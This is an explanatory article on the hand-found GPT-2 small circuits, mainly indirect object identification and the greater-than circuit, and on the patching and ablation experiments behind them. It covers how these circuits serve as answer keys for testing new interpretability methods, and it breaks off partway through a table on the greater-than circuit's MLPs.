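# Published GPT-2 circuits as test cases for interpretability methods

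## GPT-2, circuits, and the use of a worked case

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers worked out by hand which internal parts of the smallest model, GPT-2 small, carry out a few narrow tasks. The set of parts that carries out a task is called a circuit. The best-known task is indirect object identification (IOI), for example completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a trained network's computations as steps a person can follow.

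Researchers have since also used the circuits to test new interpretability methods. They often try a new method on GPT-2 small first and compare its results with the earlier findings. To judge how informative such a comparison is, a reader needs some idea of how the model works and of the experiments behind a published circuit.

### From prompt to prediction

GPT-2 small splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one vector for the token itself and one for its position in the prompt. This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. In each of the model's twelve layers, twelve attention heads copy information between positions and add their outputs to the stream. Then a feed-forward block, the MLP, processes each position separately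 and adds its output too. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. In the example, the final token is "to", and the model answers correctly if "Mary" has a higher logit than "John".

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of this process that later circuit work took over. The residual stream does no processing of its own. It is only a sum, so whatever a head writes in layer 3 is still there for a head in layer 9 to read, unless some component in between deletes it. The twelve heads of a layer also work in parallel and add their outputs independently, which is why it makes sense to talk about the contribution of a single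 head. (Researchers write heads as layer.head, counting from 0, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.)

Each head does two separable jobs. Its query and key matrices determine where it attends: the model compares a query vector computed at the current position with a key vector at each position up to and including that one, and a softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to one. Its value and output matrices determine what it writes once it has attended somewhere. If A(i,j) is the weight that position i places on position j, and x(j) is the residual stream at j, then leaving aside normalisation the head adds this to the stream at position i:

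output(i) = Σⱼ A(i,j) · W_OV · x(j)

Here W_OV is the product of the output and value matrices, and the attention weights A depend only on the query and key matrices and the residual stream. A head that copies names will therefore use the same W_OV to raise the logit for "Mary" if it attends to "Mary" and for "John" if it attends to "John". Explaining why the model gives the right answer requires explaining the attention as well as the copying, and the two explanations can involve different parts of the model.

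The usual measure of success on IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the IOI circuit, reports an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences. At that difference, the model gives the correct name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The model ranked the correct name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but the average probability of the correct name was 49%, since many words other than names can follow "to".

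The difference between two names' logits reflects a component's contribution more directly than probability does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that components add to the residual stream, and logits are very nearly a linear function of it. Adding 2 to a logit, however, can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Taking the difference also cancels anything that makes all names more likely, which is a separate ability from choosing between them. But damage that pushes the model towards indifference lowers the logit of a wrong answer it had favoured, and so can look like an improvement.

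### Circuits

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another, and a circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Because the residual stream carries every output forward, each component has edges to all later ones. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

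The number of nodes in a circuit depends on how finely one divides the model. A researcher can treat a head as one node, split it into its query, key and value inputs, or give it a separate node at every token position. The IOI circuit of 2022 includes 26 of the model's 144 heads (18%), but only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. An older definition, from work on vision networks, uses meaningful directions in the activations as nodes instead of whole components. Two circuits for the same behaviour may therefore be hard to compare even when both are right.

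### Patching one prompt

Most of the evidence for a circuit comes from activation patching, in which a researcher replaces part of the model's internal state on one prompt with the corresponding part from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. On the IOI sentence they go as follows:

1. Run the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and store the output of every head.
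2. Run a corrupted prompt with one word changed: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" should be negative.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head, say 9.9, with its stored value from the clean run. Everything after that head recomputes as normal.

The head's score is the fraction of the gap that the patch closes. It equals the patched logit difference minus the corrupted one, divided by the clean one minus the corrupted one. In a made-up example where the clean prompt gives 3.5, the corrupted prompt −3.5 and the patched run 0, the head scores 0.5. Repeating the patched run for each of the 144 heads shows which heads matter.

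It is a map of the heads that matter to the difference between the two prompts, though. A head that detects that some name should come next does the same thing on both, and patching will miss it entirely. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt, each of which brings out something else. Applied to this sentence, they look like this:

| Names in the corrupted prompt (clean: Mary, John … John) | What patching can trace |
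|---|---|
| John, Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position, since the answer still comes first |
| Mary, John … Mary | Both the name and the position of the answer |
| Mary, John … Alice | The components that depend on a name being repeated at all |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | All components relevant to the task |

The direction of the patch also matters. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean activations they replace. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that the two tests can give different results. Suppose component C works only if A and B both deliver the right input. Restoring A alone doesn't fix C, because B is still wrong, but corrupting either one breaks C. If C instead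 needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough and corrupting either alone does no harm, so noising one component at a time misses both A and B. GPT-2 small contains this kind of redundancy, including heads that take over when others fail.

Activation patching also doesn't show how a head influences the result, since changing its output can affect everything downstream. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one route. Suppose we want to know whether head 8.6 helps by changing where head 9.9 attends. The original prompt is the IOI sentence, and the new prompt has the same grammar but three unrelated names, so it has no correct answer.

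1. Run both prompts and store all activations.
2. Begin a further run on the original prompt, holding every head at its stored original output except 8.6, which receives its output from the three-name prompt.
3. Let the MLPs and the normalisation steps recompute, so that they respond to this one change.
4. Record the query vector that 9.9 would compute from the altered stream.
5. Run the original prompt once more with only this query replaced, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

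If the logit difference falls, 8.6 affects it through the query of 9.9. Wang and colleagues found such a fall for 8.6 when they patched the queries of 9.9 and two similar heads together. Because step 2 freezes the other heads, the effect cannot pass through a third head, but it can pass through an MLP, so "direct" here means only that no other head lies on the path. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned the technique into a general formalism that, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), covers any number of paths through an arbitrary computational graph.

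The extra work seems necessary. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the IOI circuit by patching whole heads one at a time and averaging the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Every head they detected was in the published circuit, but they found only one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output. They concluded that finding the full circuit takes both path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

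### Three ways to remove a component

To test a finished circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. But there is no natural way to turn off a head in a transformer, and ablation methods differ in what they remove.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. For a head that writes "Mary" into the stream, this removes the particular name, the fact that the output is a name, and any constant amount the head adds on every prompt. If later components depend on that constant, removing it breaks the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy. Activations leaving their usual range is still a known risk of patching, and especially of zero ablation, according to the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers.

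Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what is ablated. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. Ordinary IOI sentences all repeat one name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which the task depends on. They also took the average separately for each sentence template, so that a given position always held the same part of speech.

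Resample ablation, another name for noising, replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt. This removes whatever distinguishes the two prompts and keeps what they share, and the replacement is an output the model really produces. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method because more interpretability projects had used it, and they cite a 2022 argument by Chan and others that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could actually have. However, resampling also adds information. If the correct answer to the other prompt is "John", the patched head may actively promote "John", so the measured damage includes the effect of this wrong signal as well as the loss of the right one.

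Adding random noise to the input, another common way of corrupting a prompt, has also caused problems. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second mention of the subject, it largely wiped out head 0.10's normal attention pattern. The head then appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps. A circuit's score can depend on which of these options the evaluator chose.

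### Why try a method where the answer is already known

Suppose a new algorithm identifies 40 edges as the mechanism a model uses for some task. This is hard to check because training leaves no readable record of the mechanism. One can run the 40 edges alone and see whether they still produce the behaviour, but Wang and colleagues give a simple case where that test is not strict enough. If a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which suffices, a method that finds only one will pass the test while missing the other.

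Researchers first try a method on behaviours for which someone has already done the slow work of finding the circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues describe that work as choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, deciding how finely to divide the model, and then patching repeatedly until only the necessary parts remain. They automated the patching step and tested the result against circuits that earlier teams had found manually. They wanted to know whether the algorithm finds the parts that produce the behaviour and leaves out the parts that do not. Researchers can check both by counting matches with the published circuit.

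Agreement with a published circuit supports a method only to the extent that the circuit is correct. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since an extra head in the algorithm's output could be the algorithm's mistake or a head the human researchers overlooked. Conmy and colleagues concede that the manual circuits probably include superfluous edges and miss important ones, and call their own "ground-truth" "not 100% reliable". Even the reported size of the IOI circuit varies, from 26 heads in the 2022 text to 28 in the abstract of the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild*. The manual circuits came from patching experiments, so a new method that also relies on patching could agree with them because of a shared blind spot.

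A published circuit is a conclusion researchers drew from experiments on a model whose workings nobody designed, and it may be incomplete or wrong. Testing a method against a known correct answer requires a model whose mechanism somebody set beforehand, for instance by compiling a program into its weights.

### Why GPT-2 small

Some of the reasons for using GPT-2 are practical. OpenAI published its weights, which it never did for GPT-3 or GPT-4, and circuit research is impossible without them because patching changes a model's internal activations while it runs. GPT-2 is also small. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues tests candidate edges one at a time, which is feasible for a small model with 32,000 edges but quickly becomes too slow beyond that. There are faster approximations, such as attribution patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* describes as using gradients to estimate the effects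 of all the patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. But these estimates need to be checked against the slow method, and that is also easiest in a small model.

Software strengthened the habit. Neel Nanda's library TransformerLens lets a user store any internal activation and edit it during a run, which is most of what patching requires. Its quick-start example loads GPT-2 small, and its *Exploratory Analysis Demo* walks the user through an attempt to replicate the IOI analysis. A newcomer can easily encounter the model, the tools and the circuit in one afternoon. But the library no longer ties users to GPT-2. It now supports more than 9,000 models, up from a little over 40 in an earlier version.

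Newer models lack the stock of earlier results that GPT-2 small has. When the IOI paper appeared, Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". With so few worked cases, anyone who needed one had little choice, and each further study of GPT-2 small made the model more convenient for the next. Wang and colleagues had defended their narrow focus by comparing it to the study of model organisms in biology, where close work on one species leads to discoveries that hold for others. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the answer, but not all of these heads attended to the two names.

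## The indirect object identification circuit

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John, who gives the drink, is the subject (S), and Mary, who receives it, is the indirect object (IO). Wang and colleagues call the first "John" S1 and the second S2. They also label the word after S1 ("went") as S1+1 and the last word ("to"), where the model makes its prediction, as END.

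### The sentences

The team generated its sentences from 15 templates, such as "While [B] and [A] were working at the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of common words. Each of these words is a single token, so sentences from the same template line up token by token when the team averages over them. Each template comes in two orders, with the repeated name either first or second in the opening clause. If the answer always came first, a model could solve the task by copying the first name, without detecting the repetition.

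The corrupted sentences, which supplied the replacement activations for both path patching and mean ablation, fill the same templates with three unrelated names.

On the ordinary sentences, the model has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and a success rate of 99.3%, but its results vary a lot from sentence to sentence. In the eight prompts of the TransformerLens demo notebook, the logit difference ranges from 1.72 to 5.77. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran the model on all of the roughly 9 million sentences that fit the templates with the repeated name first, and found that it preferred the subject in 1.348% of them. Many of the failures involve particular names. When the subject is Lisa and the indirect object is Katie, the average logit difference is 0.02, so the model barely separates the two. Wang and colleagues averaged their measurements over many sentences, so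 their circuit accounts for the model's average behavior but doesn't explain why Lisa is harder than other names.

### How the parts fit together

Three steps solve the task: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that their circuit implements this algorithm. The circuit does this without a literal list, by changing where its last heads attend so that they copy "Mary" instead of "John".

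In the example, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information less directly, relying on previous token heads to mark "went" as the word after "John". S-inhibition heads at "to" attend to the second "John" and copy this information to the final position. Name mover heads form their queries from the stream at that position, and the copied information lowers their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, and backup name mover heads do some of the copying if the regular name mover heads are missing.

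| Class | Heads | Where they act | Where they mostly attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | IO, S1 or S2, depending on the head |

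The team found these heads in roughly the reverse order. They started at the output and, at each stage, looked for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had just found.

### Heads that write the answer

To find the last heads in the chain, Wang and colleagues patched only the direct path from each head to the logits at END, one head at a time, using the head's output on a three-name sentence. Only a few heads, all in the final layers, had much effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it, so these last two heads normally weaken the model's preference for the right answer.

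The first three heads attend to the IO with an average weight of 0.59, and the team guessed that they copy whatever they attend to. They checked this in two ways. Over 500 sentences, they compared a head's attention to a name with how strongly its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81. But a correlation on IOI sentences doesn't show that the heads copy names in general, so the team also computed a "copy score" from the weights:

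1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's W_OV matrix, which gives what the head would write if it attended to that name alone.
3. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token.
4. Count how often, over 1,000 samples, the name itself is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

All three heads had copy scores above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. Their role is probably the best supported in the circuit, since the evidence from the weights agrees with the evidence from behaviour.

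The negative name movers score 98% on the same test when the sign of W_OV is reversed, against 12% for an average head. It is less clear why a model would learn to lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, because the training loss is very high when a model is confident and wrong. They didn't test this, and later researchers proposed a more specific explanation. The heads have a similar effect on random tokens repeated in the same order, where they lower the score of the token that would continue the repetition.

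In his demo notebook for TransformerLens, Neel Nanda found the most important of these heads with a method that takes less compute. Because the final residual stream is a sum, he could measure how far each head's contribution to it favours one name over the other. On average over his eight prompts, head 9.9 contributed 2.99, compared with 3.55 for the whole model. He got a similar result by reading off a prediction after each layer. The model can't do the task before layer 7, attention in layer 9 supplies almost all of the preference for the right name, and the later layers reduce it.

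### Heads that redirect attention

The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs that attention. The key at "Mary" can't carry much about the task, because Mary comes early in the sentence and a position only has access to the words before it. The team therefore focused on the name movers' queries at END. When they path-patched each earlier head's route to those queries, the logit difference dropped significantly for heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to the IO. The team called these four S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce attention to the subject.

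The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51. They could be passing on two kinds of information about the subject. The token signal is its identity, roughly "avoid John", and the position signal is its location, roughly "avoid the place where the repeated name first stood". Both signals lead to the same answer on ordinary sentences, so the team built sentences in which they lead to different answers.

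They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the four heads' outputs with the outputs the same heads had produced on another sentence. The names in the table follow the running example, in which the repeated name comes second, and the figures are averages over the team's dataset.

| Names in the other sentence | Place of the repeated name | Repeated name | Logit difference for the original answer |
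|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … John (unchanged) | Second | John | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob … Bob | Second | Unrelated | 2.45 |
| John, Mary … Mary | Second | Mary | 1.77 |
| John, Mary … John | First | John | −0.99 |
| Bob, Alice … Bob | First | Unrelated | −1.96 |
| Mary, John … Mary | First | Mary | −3.16 |

The name of the repeated person makes some difference, but the position matters more. In the third row, the four heads carry the wrong name and the right position, and the model still prefers Mary. In the fourth, they carry the right name and the wrong position, and it prefers John. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits the results, with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

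logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

Here P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the token signal is the original name, 0 if it is an unrelated name and −1 if it is the IO.

The position signal seems to give a distance rather than an absolute place in the sentence. When the team patched in outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2, the logit difference only changed from 3.56 to 3.57. They described the heads as communicating through pointers, because one head passes on the location of a piece of information and another retrieves it. This test is most of their evidence that the pointer is relative, and they could not say how the model encodes it.

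### Heads that detect the repetition

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of S1 without attending to S1, so that information must already be at S2. Wang and colleagues traced the inputs to these heads again and found that their values, meaning what they copy from S2, mattered most. Four heads acting at S2 had a significant effect through these values. Two, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to S1, and the other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after it.

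The team called the first pair duplicate token heads. To test whether these heads respond to repetition in general, they ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most from a token to its earlier copy.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, a type researchers already knew from work on repeated text. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head at the second "A" attends to "B" and predicts that "B" comes next. A previous token head has already written to the residual stream at "B" that the preceding token was "A", and the induction head finds "B" by matching its current token against this record. In the IOI sentence, the induction heads at the second "John" therefore attend to "went".

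The team then looked for the previous token heads behind this mechanism by patching the paths from other heads to the induction heads' keys at S1+1. They found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which also attended most to the previous token on random sequences. On the same sequences, heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the strongest induction pattern and among the twenty that contributed most to predicting the next token.

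But predicting "went" after the second "John" does not help with IOI. The circuit depends on where the induction heads attended, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads' output conveys this. The TransformerLens notebook also treats the use of induction heads as odd, since the model has simpler duplicate token heads for detecting repeated tokens. The notebook suggests, as a best guess, that GPT-2 small had induction heads anyway, for continuing repeated text, and that training reused them because they respond to repeated tokens.

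To test whether these early heads supply the position signal, the team patched in their outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop. The early heads therefore account for most of the position signal but very little of the token signal. Presumably the S-inhibition heads read the name directly from S2, where it is the current token.

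Wang and colleagues found three more heads with a weaker search, through the S-inhibition heads' keys, which influence how much those heads attend to S2. They classed 0.10 as a "fuzzy" duplicate token head and 5.8 and 5.9 as "fuzzy" induction heads. Head 0.10 doesn't show up as a duplicate detector on random tokens, but on ordinary web text it attends to earlier copies of names. Head 5.8 gives S1+1 an attention weight of less than 0.1, and 5.9 also attends to words before the subject. The team hypothesised that the three heads amplify the position signal. The circuit includes them just as it includes 5.5 and 3.0, but there is much less evidence for what they do.

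The demo notebook's coarser experiments support the broad order of events. Nanda swapped the second name so that the right answer changed, then restored the original residual stream at one position and layer at a time. In the early layers, only restoring it at S2 recovered the original answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moved to the last word. When he patched heads' attention patterns and values separately, he found that the early heads and the name movers affected the answer through their attention patterns, and the S-inhibition heads through their values. That fits the published account, in which the S-inhibition heads always attend to S2 and pass on the information that earlier heads wrote there.

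### Heads that take over

By this stage Wang and colleagues had traced a complete path from the repeated name to the answer. They then ablated all three name movers at once to see whether they had overlooked other copying heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the ablation to ruin performance.

The team then removed the name movers and repeated the search for heads that write directly to the logits. Other heads now raised the right answer's logit, which they had not done before. Using a threshold of 2%, the team kept the eight heads with the largest effects that belonged to no other class, and called them backup name movers. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name movers even when the name movers are intact. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to the IO and S1 and copy both, 11.2 attends more to S1, and 9.7 attends to S2.

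In his notebook, Nanda measures how the model compensates for the removal of a single head, 9.9. The head directly contributes 2.99 to the average logit difference, so removing it should have cut the difference from 3.55 to 0.57, but it fell only to 2.92. Backup head 10.10 accounted for only part of the recovery, adding about 0.8. The negative name mover, 10.7, added about 1 because it suppressed the answer less once 9.9 no longer wrote it.

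Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause but did not test the idea. Dropout randomly removes some of a network's activations at each training step, which could teach the network not to rely too much on any one part. Later work on these heads looked at other explanations.

The choice of these eight backup heads was also partly arbitrary, as the team acknowledged. They reported that swapping some for others doesn't significantly change the circuit's behavior, and between versions of the paper they added 9.0 and dropped 11.3. So a new method that returns 9.9 but not 11.9 may have missed very little, which matters if someone uses the list as an answer key.

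### Three tests of the finished circuit

The backup heads had shown that a mechanism can look complete when it isn't, so Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the circuit as a whole. All three use F(C), the average logit difference on IOI sentences when every head outside a given set C is mean-ablated. For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56.

Faithfulness asks whether the circuit on its own performs like the full model:

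|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

For the 26 heads, the gap is 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. The team ablated only attention heads and left all twelve MLPs running, so this does not mean that the 26 heads can do the task by themselves. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) also point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the published circuit specifies the edges between heads, while the test ablated whole nodes. The test might therefore miss wrong connections in a diagram that has the right heads. Later measurements of the circuit's faithfulness vary a good deal with the method.

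Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still agree after the same damage to both:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set of heads K in the circuit.

The symbol ∖ means "without". A circuit that includes only one of two identical mechanisms fails this criterion. If K is the included mechanism, removing it leaves the circuit unable to do the task, while the full model can still use the other mechanism. The name movers are a real example. Removing them barely hurts the full model's performance, but would badly hurt the performance of a circuit that lacked the backup heads.

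The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test every K, so the team tried three ways of choosing. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps. Building sets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, gave gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). Model and circuit differ only in the heads outside the circuit, so those heads must matter a lot in at least some damaged versions of the model. The team couldn't say what those heads were doing. The sets that produced the large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and one such set consisted of 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9.

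Minimality asks whether each head contributes anything:

for every head v in C, there should be some set K of other heads in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The test uses the set K because some heads are redundant. Removing one duplicate token head may have little effect while two others remain, so the test removes the others first and then measures the effect of removing the last one. By this measure, every head accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference, but the effects varied widely. With the other three induction heads already removed, removing 5.5 lowers the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97, a drop of about a third of the model's original logit difference. For backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the drop is from 0.45 to 0.41, barely over 1% of the original.

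The test is also lenient. One well-chosen K is enough for a head to pass, and because the test uses an absolute value, a head can pass even if the circuit does better without it. For example, with heads 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing name mover head 9.6 raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

The same measurements show how much the circuit depends on each class of heads. The intact circuit has a logit difference of 2.62 in these runs. Removing all four S-inhibition heads lowers it to 0.24, removing all three duplicate token heads to 0.60, removing all four induction heads to 0.97, and removing both previous token heads to 1.31. The intact circuit's 2.62 is below the 3.10 implied by a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it is safer to compare these figures with each other than with the headline result.

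Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads. The simpler circuit contains the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads, and leaves out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap is only 0.1, so judged only by closeness to the model's score, it is better than the full circuit, which has twice as many heads. This is probably because the simpler circuit has no negative name movers to lower its score.

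The 13-head circuit's weakness is completeness. When the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the full model did much better than the 13-head circuit, while the 26-head circuit kept up with the model. On the greedily chosen sets, both circuits failed about equally badly. The case for the larger circuit therefore rests on the two easier tests. A method that recovers only the 13 heads has found a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, but it will still lose points when scored against the published list.

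### Repeating the other name

The circuit picks out the right name by detecting that the other one occurs twice, so a sentence that also repeats the IO should confuse the model. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between "John and Mary went to the store" and the sentence in which John gives something away. To control for the effect of adding any sentence, they also tested prompts in which the inserted sentence repeated the subject.

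| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the IO | Model prefers S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Subject repeated once more | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| IO repeated | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The model did slightly better on the control than on ordinary sentences, so the extra sentence is not the cause. Repeating the IO hurts the model's performance, as expected from the circuit.

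This is a modest success, though. The team admitted that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit, given enough effort. The three-step algorithm, taken literally, also predicts a worse failure than the model showed. If both names occur twice, the algorithm discards both and has none left to output, yet the model still preferred the IO in more than three quarters of cases. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found much the same with their own sentences of this kind. Their average logit difference of 2.12 corresponds to odds of about 89 to 11 for the IO.

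Wang and colleagues described part of what changes inside the model. In the altered sentences, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second mention of the IO as well as to S2. The ordinary and three-name sentences have no second mention of the IO, so the analysis behind the circuit doesn't show how the heads divide their attention between such a mention and S2.

### What the circuit left unexplained

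The circuit's largest omission is the MLPs. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads because only heads move information between positions, and moving the right name is most of the task. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. The later MLPs are therefore collectively necessary, and the circuit doesn't explain what they do.

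Ablating only the first MLP also reversed the model's preference. Nanda suspects that this has little to do with IOI. In his notebook, he suggests that the first MLP in GPT-2 small acts as an extension of the token vectors, and that later layers identify the word at a position mostly from its output. He had only suggestive evidence for this.

Another gap is how the S-inhibition heads come to attend to S2, which matters because everything after them depends on it. The fuzzy heads influence their keys, but the team found no head with a significant direct effect on their queries, so it is not clear what makes a head at "to" attend to the second "John" rather than some other word. The team also did not study the normalisation steps, which rescale the stream before each component reads it.

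The evidence for several of the heads' roles also comes more from attention patterns than from the weights. The team said that for lack of time they had not checked whether the duplicate token heads' query and key matrices detect matching tokens, or whether their output matrices copy position information. They hadn't done the equivalent analysis for the induction heads either. In Nanda's walkthrough of the paper, co-authors Alexandre Variengien and Arthur Conmy proposed follow-up projects on many of these points. Variengien thought it would be hard to explain the encoding of the position signal, the role of the MLPs and the S-inhibition heads' attention in the repeated-IO sentences. He thought it would be easier to work out from the weights how the duplicate token heads recognise a match, and how head 4.11 attends so precisely to the previous token.

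## The greater-than circuit and other published GPT-2 studies

The IOI circuit consists of attention heads and leaves the role of the MLPs unexplained. In another well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, the MLPs perform most of the computation. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any number from 33 to 99 makes sense as the next token, and the model puts most of its probability on those numbers.

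### A task with many right answers

The team generated sentences of the form "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY the last two digits of the start year. They used 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". GPT-2's tokeniser keeps common years such as 1700 whole and splits rarer ones in two, so 1732 becomes "17" and "32". The team used only years that split, because in normal text "00" would never follow "17" as a separate token. They also left out the first and last of these years in each century, so that every sentence has at least one right and one wrong answer.

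A logit difference between two words doesn't suit a task with dozens of right answers. Hanna and colleagues instead added up the probabilities on each side of the start year:

probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

Here p(y) is the probability of the two-digit number y. Over 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%, where 100% would mean that all the probability was on valid end years. But a model that always predicted "99" would also score 100%. The team therefore also measured "cutoff sharpness", p(YY+1) − p(YY−1), which is above zero only if the probability rises around the start year. It averaged 6.0%. The probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because few of the wars and pilgrimages in the training text lasted longer.

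The team made the corrupted prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to "01". A component that normally makes every year after 32 more likely will then do the same for every year after 01, including the wrong answers from 02 to 32. These prompts can't reveal the components that make the model expect a year at all.

### Heads that bring the year and MLPs that compare

As with IOI, the search used path patching and started from the output. The team patched each component's direct contribution to the logits and found that MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 mattered most. The start year is several tokens back, so attention heads have to bring it to the position where these MLPs act. The team then patched the routes into each MLP, starting with MLP 11. MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLPs before it, MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 relied on six more heads: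 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. The circuit therefore has seven heads and four MLPs.

The heads attend from the final "17" to the "32". To see what they write, the team used the "logit lens", which multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix as if it were the model's final output. The heads raised the logit of the start year more than that of any other token. This alone would make the model answer "32", which is wrong, so the MLPs have to turn the number into a preference for larger ones. The logit lens results differ between MLPs. The team also measured how much performance fell when they patched an MLP's direct route to the logits or its routes through later MLPs.

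| MLP | Years it raises | Drop from patching the direct route | Drop from patching the indirect routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Mainly the start year | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Roughly the first 50 years after the start year | Not given | No later MLP to act through |

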